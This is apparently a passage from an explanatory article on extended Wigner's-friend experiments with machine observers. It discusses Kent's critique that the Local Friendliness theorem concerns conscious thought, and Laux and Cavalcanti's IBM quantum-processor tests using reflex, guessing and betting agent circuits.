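Physical Supervenience requires only that the physical basis of a thought be in the hardware, so it allows that basis to be either the memory configuration or the processor's atoms. Wiseman and colleagues expect most people to identify Quall-E's thoughts with logical states of the processor during normal operation, but they say that little is uncontroversial once the processor is in a superposition.

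### Conscious thoughts and duplicate friends

Wiseman and colleagues stated the theorem in terms of thoughts rather than consciousness to avoid disputes about what consciousness is. Adrian Kent doubts that they can avoid them. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, suggests that their reasons for the assumptions only work if "thoughtfulness" is replaced by "consciousness" or "conscious thoughtfulness". For example, they defend Ego Absolutism by citing Descartes, who was surer of his own thoughts than of anything else. But that certainty seems to belong to conscious thoughts, since nobody has it about the unconscious processing that lets them recognise a face.

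With Kent's change, Friendliness would be the assumption that a machine with cognitive abilities like mine has conscious thoughts as real as mine. The theorem would then be about experience, but its conclusion would be easier to avoid. Someone who thinks silicon can't be conscious can accept the original assumption, because it doesn't require thoughts to feel like anything, but would have to reject the new one. D'Ariano and Faggin would also have to reject it if the machine's thoughts were classical information that anyone could copy.

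Kent also finds a gap in the proof. If a scanner made a perfect replica of a person and both were conscious, each could truthfully say that their own thoughts are real without qualification. Something similar might happen in the sealed laboratory, with one friend before the measurement, two after it and one again after the reversal. "The friend's result" would then not refer to a single value, and the inequality wouldn't follow. Kent stresses that this could happen in a single world where Alice is never duplicated, so the proof needs an extra assumption to exclude it.

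A classical thought experiment in Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* (2026) shows how this might work. A woman called Freya is duplicated, and one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Both then go back to sleep, lose their memories of the rooms and merge into one Freya. She can't say which colour she saw, because she has no more claim to have been one copy than the other. Müller limits his argument to observations that someone could report, and excludes the felt quality of experience.

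If memory fixes experience, the friend on the quantum computer also has one experience before the measurement, two while the records differ, and one after the reversal. Someone who holds this view can say both thoughts were fully real and reject the step that assigns the friend a single c. Whether this differs from Everett's answer depends on whether a thought that belongs to one branch can be fully real.

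### Agents with one or two memory qubits

Physicists have begun with much simpler friends than Quall-E. In *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024), Zeng and colleagues ran the test on quantum computers and graded the friends by a measure called the branch factor. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, instead gave the friend something to do with its result. They used ibm_marrakesh, an IBM quantum processor, and four small circuits:

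- The reflex agent stores its result in one memory qubit and switches on another qubit if the result was 1. It is essentially the silver-atom machine with a lamp attached.
- The guessing agent stores a first result and guesses that a second measurement will agree. Between the two, the circuit rotates the measured qubit so that the guess is right 75% of the time.
- The betting agent bets that the second result will be 1. The chance of this is 1/4 after a 0 and 3/4 after a 1, and the agent stakes the same amount, which is the least that the rules allow.
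- The fixed-bet agent always stakes 3/4, whatever its first result.

The experimenters worked out these policies in advance, so the circuits only carry them out. For some of Alice's settings, the processor runs the agent's whole sequence backwards, including the guess or bet, and then measures the original qubit.

Each agent went through 10 runs of 10,000 repetitions. The table gives the value of S, which should be 0 or less if Local Friendliness holds.

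| Agent | Memory qubits | Two-qubit gates when Alice undoes the agent | S in a simulation with noise | S on the processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 1 | 5 | 0.679 | 0.465 |
| Guessing | 2 | 7 | 0.666 | 0.435 |
| Fixed-bet | 2 | 7 | 0.676 | 0.378 |
| Betting | 2 | 9 | 0.663 | 0.306 |

The reflex agent's experiment succeeded on the four targets about 80.8% of the time and the betting agent's about 78.8%, against a limit of 75% and an ideal of 85.4%. The standard errors of S are between 0.009 and 0.019, too small for chance to explain the excess over the limit.

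The proof assumes that Alice writes down exactly what Charlie's memory contains. If she gets it wrong with probability ε, the limit on S rises from 0 to 4ε, so a faulty readout might account for a positive S. To estimate ε, Laux and Cavalcanti set the memory qubit to a known value, ran the rest of the agent's circuit and checked whether the readout matched. The error was between 1.7% and 2.3%, which raises the limit to between 0.07 and 0.09. Even after subtracting three standard errors, S would stay above the limit for errors up to 6.7% for the betting agent and about 11% for the reflex agent. But the calibration circuits leave out the gate that creates the memory, so the estimate is not a guaranteed maximum, as Laux and Cavalcanti acknowledge.

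The experiment doesn't test Local Agency properly either. All the qubits were on one device, but Alice and Bob would have to be about 1.8 kilometres apart to prevent a signal from passing between them during the longest circuit. Qubits on the same processor also generated their random choices, so something in the hardware could have influenced both the choices and the results.

S falls as the agents become more sophisticated. This might be an early sign that quantum mechanics fails for observers, or it might be noise, since more sophisticated agents need more gates and each gate adds noise. Laux and Cavalcanti can't separate the two effects, and their noise model is incomplete, since it predicts nearly the same S for all four agents. The guessing and fixed-bet agents use equal numbers of gates, but the fixed-bet agent had a lower S even though it ignores its first result. This counts against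 the idea that using information lowers S, although the two circuits ran on different arrangements of qubits, which could account for the difference.

### From a violation to an experience

Hardly anyone will think that an agent with two memory qubits experiences anything. Even if Quall-E replaced it, we couldn't tell from the results whether the bits or the total state fixed its experience. Theorists use quantum mechanics to calculate S from the gates and the noise, so those who tie experience to the bits, those who tie it to the total state and those who deny that Quall-E has any experience would all predict the same value.

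Laux and Cavalcanti's evidence that their agents observed something also comes only from the runs where Alice asked for the result. In those runs, the guessing agent was right 71.5% of the time, close to the ideal 75%. When Alice undoes an agent, no guess or bet is left to score. Quall-E's report would likewise be erased in the runs that make its thought puzzling. It is reasonable to infer that Quall-E computes the same things in both kinds of run until Alice's choice takes effect. Inferring that it also has the same experience requires the version of Friendliness that mentions consciousness.

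A convincing violation would force people who accept that version to give up Local Agency, or the view that an experience depends only on what is in the machine, or the view that the machine had one experience with a single, unqualified content. Someone who thinks memory fixes experience can most easily give up the last view, by accepting either two experiences or experiences that are real only relative to a branch.

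A failure to exceed the limit might be more informative. Suppose S dropped to 0 for advanced agents on hardware with good error correction, while circuits of the same size with no agent in them still reached 0.8. Something would then be collapsing the wave function in agents but not in the other circuits. Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen have proposed a model in which consciousness causes collapse. A machine that collapsed in this way would have only one record for experience to depend on. But the experiment would show only which circuits collapse. Showing that those circuits were conscious would take a further argument, since some other feature of how they process information could be the cause.
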